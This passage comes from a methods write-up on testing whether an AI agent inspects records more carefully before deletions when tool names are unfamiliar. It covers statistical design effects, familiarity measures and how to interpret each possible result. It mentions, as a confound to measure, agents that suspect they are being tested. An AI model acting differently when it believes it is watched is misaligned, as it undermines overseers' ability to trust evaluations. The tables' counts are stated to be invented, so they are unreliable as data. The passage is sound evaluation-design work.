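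### Why repeated runs count for less

The interval of ±13 points assumes that the 200 runs in each condition are independent, which they aren't if many of them repeat the same task. For example, an agent may nearly always inspect a record when asked to "remove the Hendersons" and almost never when asked to "delete customer 4417". After a few runs of either request, further repeats add little information.

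The usual correction uses the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If each task has m runs, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 in agents' success on GAIA. The correlation for inspection may differ, but even a value of 0.3 could make the runs only as informative as a much smaller number of independent runs.

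| Tasks × runs, per condition | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 20 ± 13 |
| 100 × 2 | 1.3 | 154 | 20 ± 15 |
| 20 × 10 | 3.7 | 54 | 20 ± 25 |
| 5 × 40 | 12.7 | 16 | 20 ± 47 |

With 20 tasks and ten runs of each, the interval includes zero. With a single task, the researcher can't estimate the variation between tasks, and ±13 points would describe only that task. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error of one reading benchmark.

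The table assumes that each condition has its own tasks. Using the same tasks in all four conditions is better, as Miller recommends for comparing two models. The researcher then computes the interaction for each task and divides the standard deviation of these values by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. A request that always prompts inspection raises all four rates, so its effect largely cancels out, and only differences in how tasks respond to the names and the stakes widen the interval.

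If every run with a random tool name uses `tool_2c9f`, the result may reflect something peculiar to that string. Each task should have its own random name, and the familiar condition should also include several ordinary names, such as `delete_customer` and `delete_entry`.

### Several levels of novelty

Comparing two names can show a difference in caution, but not whether caution rises with each drop in familiarity. Testing that requires names at more levels of familiarity, and a familiarity estimate to confirm that the levels differ as intended. One possible estimate is the adapted form of PA-Tool's measure, which counts how many of the model's own proposed names nearly match the name in the experiment. The counts here are again invented.

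| Intended level | Name | Close proposals out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | `delete_record` | 21 |
| Ordinary synonym | `remove_record` | 7 |
| Unusual synonym | `purge_record` | 1 |
| Random | Three random tokens | 0 |

The estimate supports the order of the first three levels but hardly distinguishes the last two, so the researcher would add a second measure, such as the model's perplexity for each name. If a name is more conventional than intended, the researcher should use its estimated position in the analysis. The researcher must compute these numbers before looking at any behaviour, because otherwise it would be easy to choose whichever estimate happens to agree with the results.

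These levels vary only the name. A separate series can keep the names equally conventional while making the described behaviour stranger, from immediate deletion, to deletion at midnight, to the rule of `sink_record`, under which reading one record lowers another. All the descriptions should be equally complete, and the outcomes equally easy or hard to reverse. For open models, researchers can create a series by varying the amount of practice during fine-tuning, so they know the order without having to estimate it.

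| Result | What it suggests about the claim that caution tracks novelty |
|---|---|
| Inspection rises at each level, and the five controls don't remove the rise | Supports it |
| The rise is larger for irreversible deletions, with no sign of more suspicion | Supports it, and suggests that the agent weighs the consequences |
| Only random names raise inspection | Weakens it; the agent may be reacting to odd strings or suspecting a test |
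| A familiar but harder task produces the same rise | Undermines it; difficulty is enough |
| The rise disappears when a description restores lost information | Undermines it; the agent needed the information |
| Lookups rise, but wrong and irreversible deletions don't fall | Supports a claim about searching, not one about restraint |
| Inspection stays level, although the estimates and the agent's slips show that the names were unfamiliar | Undermines it for this agent and these tasks |
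| Inspection falls as novelty rises | Contradicts it |

A rise in caution is harder to classify if it disappears once the agent is told that the company generates its tool names automatically. The explanation may have removed a suspicion unrelated to unfamiliarity, or it may have made the names less strange, in which case the caution did depend on novelty. Recording how often agents suspect a test, with and without the explanation, would help to decide between the two.

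The most convincing evidence would come from training two copies of one open model on different tools and finding that each inspects more before using the tool it has not practised with.
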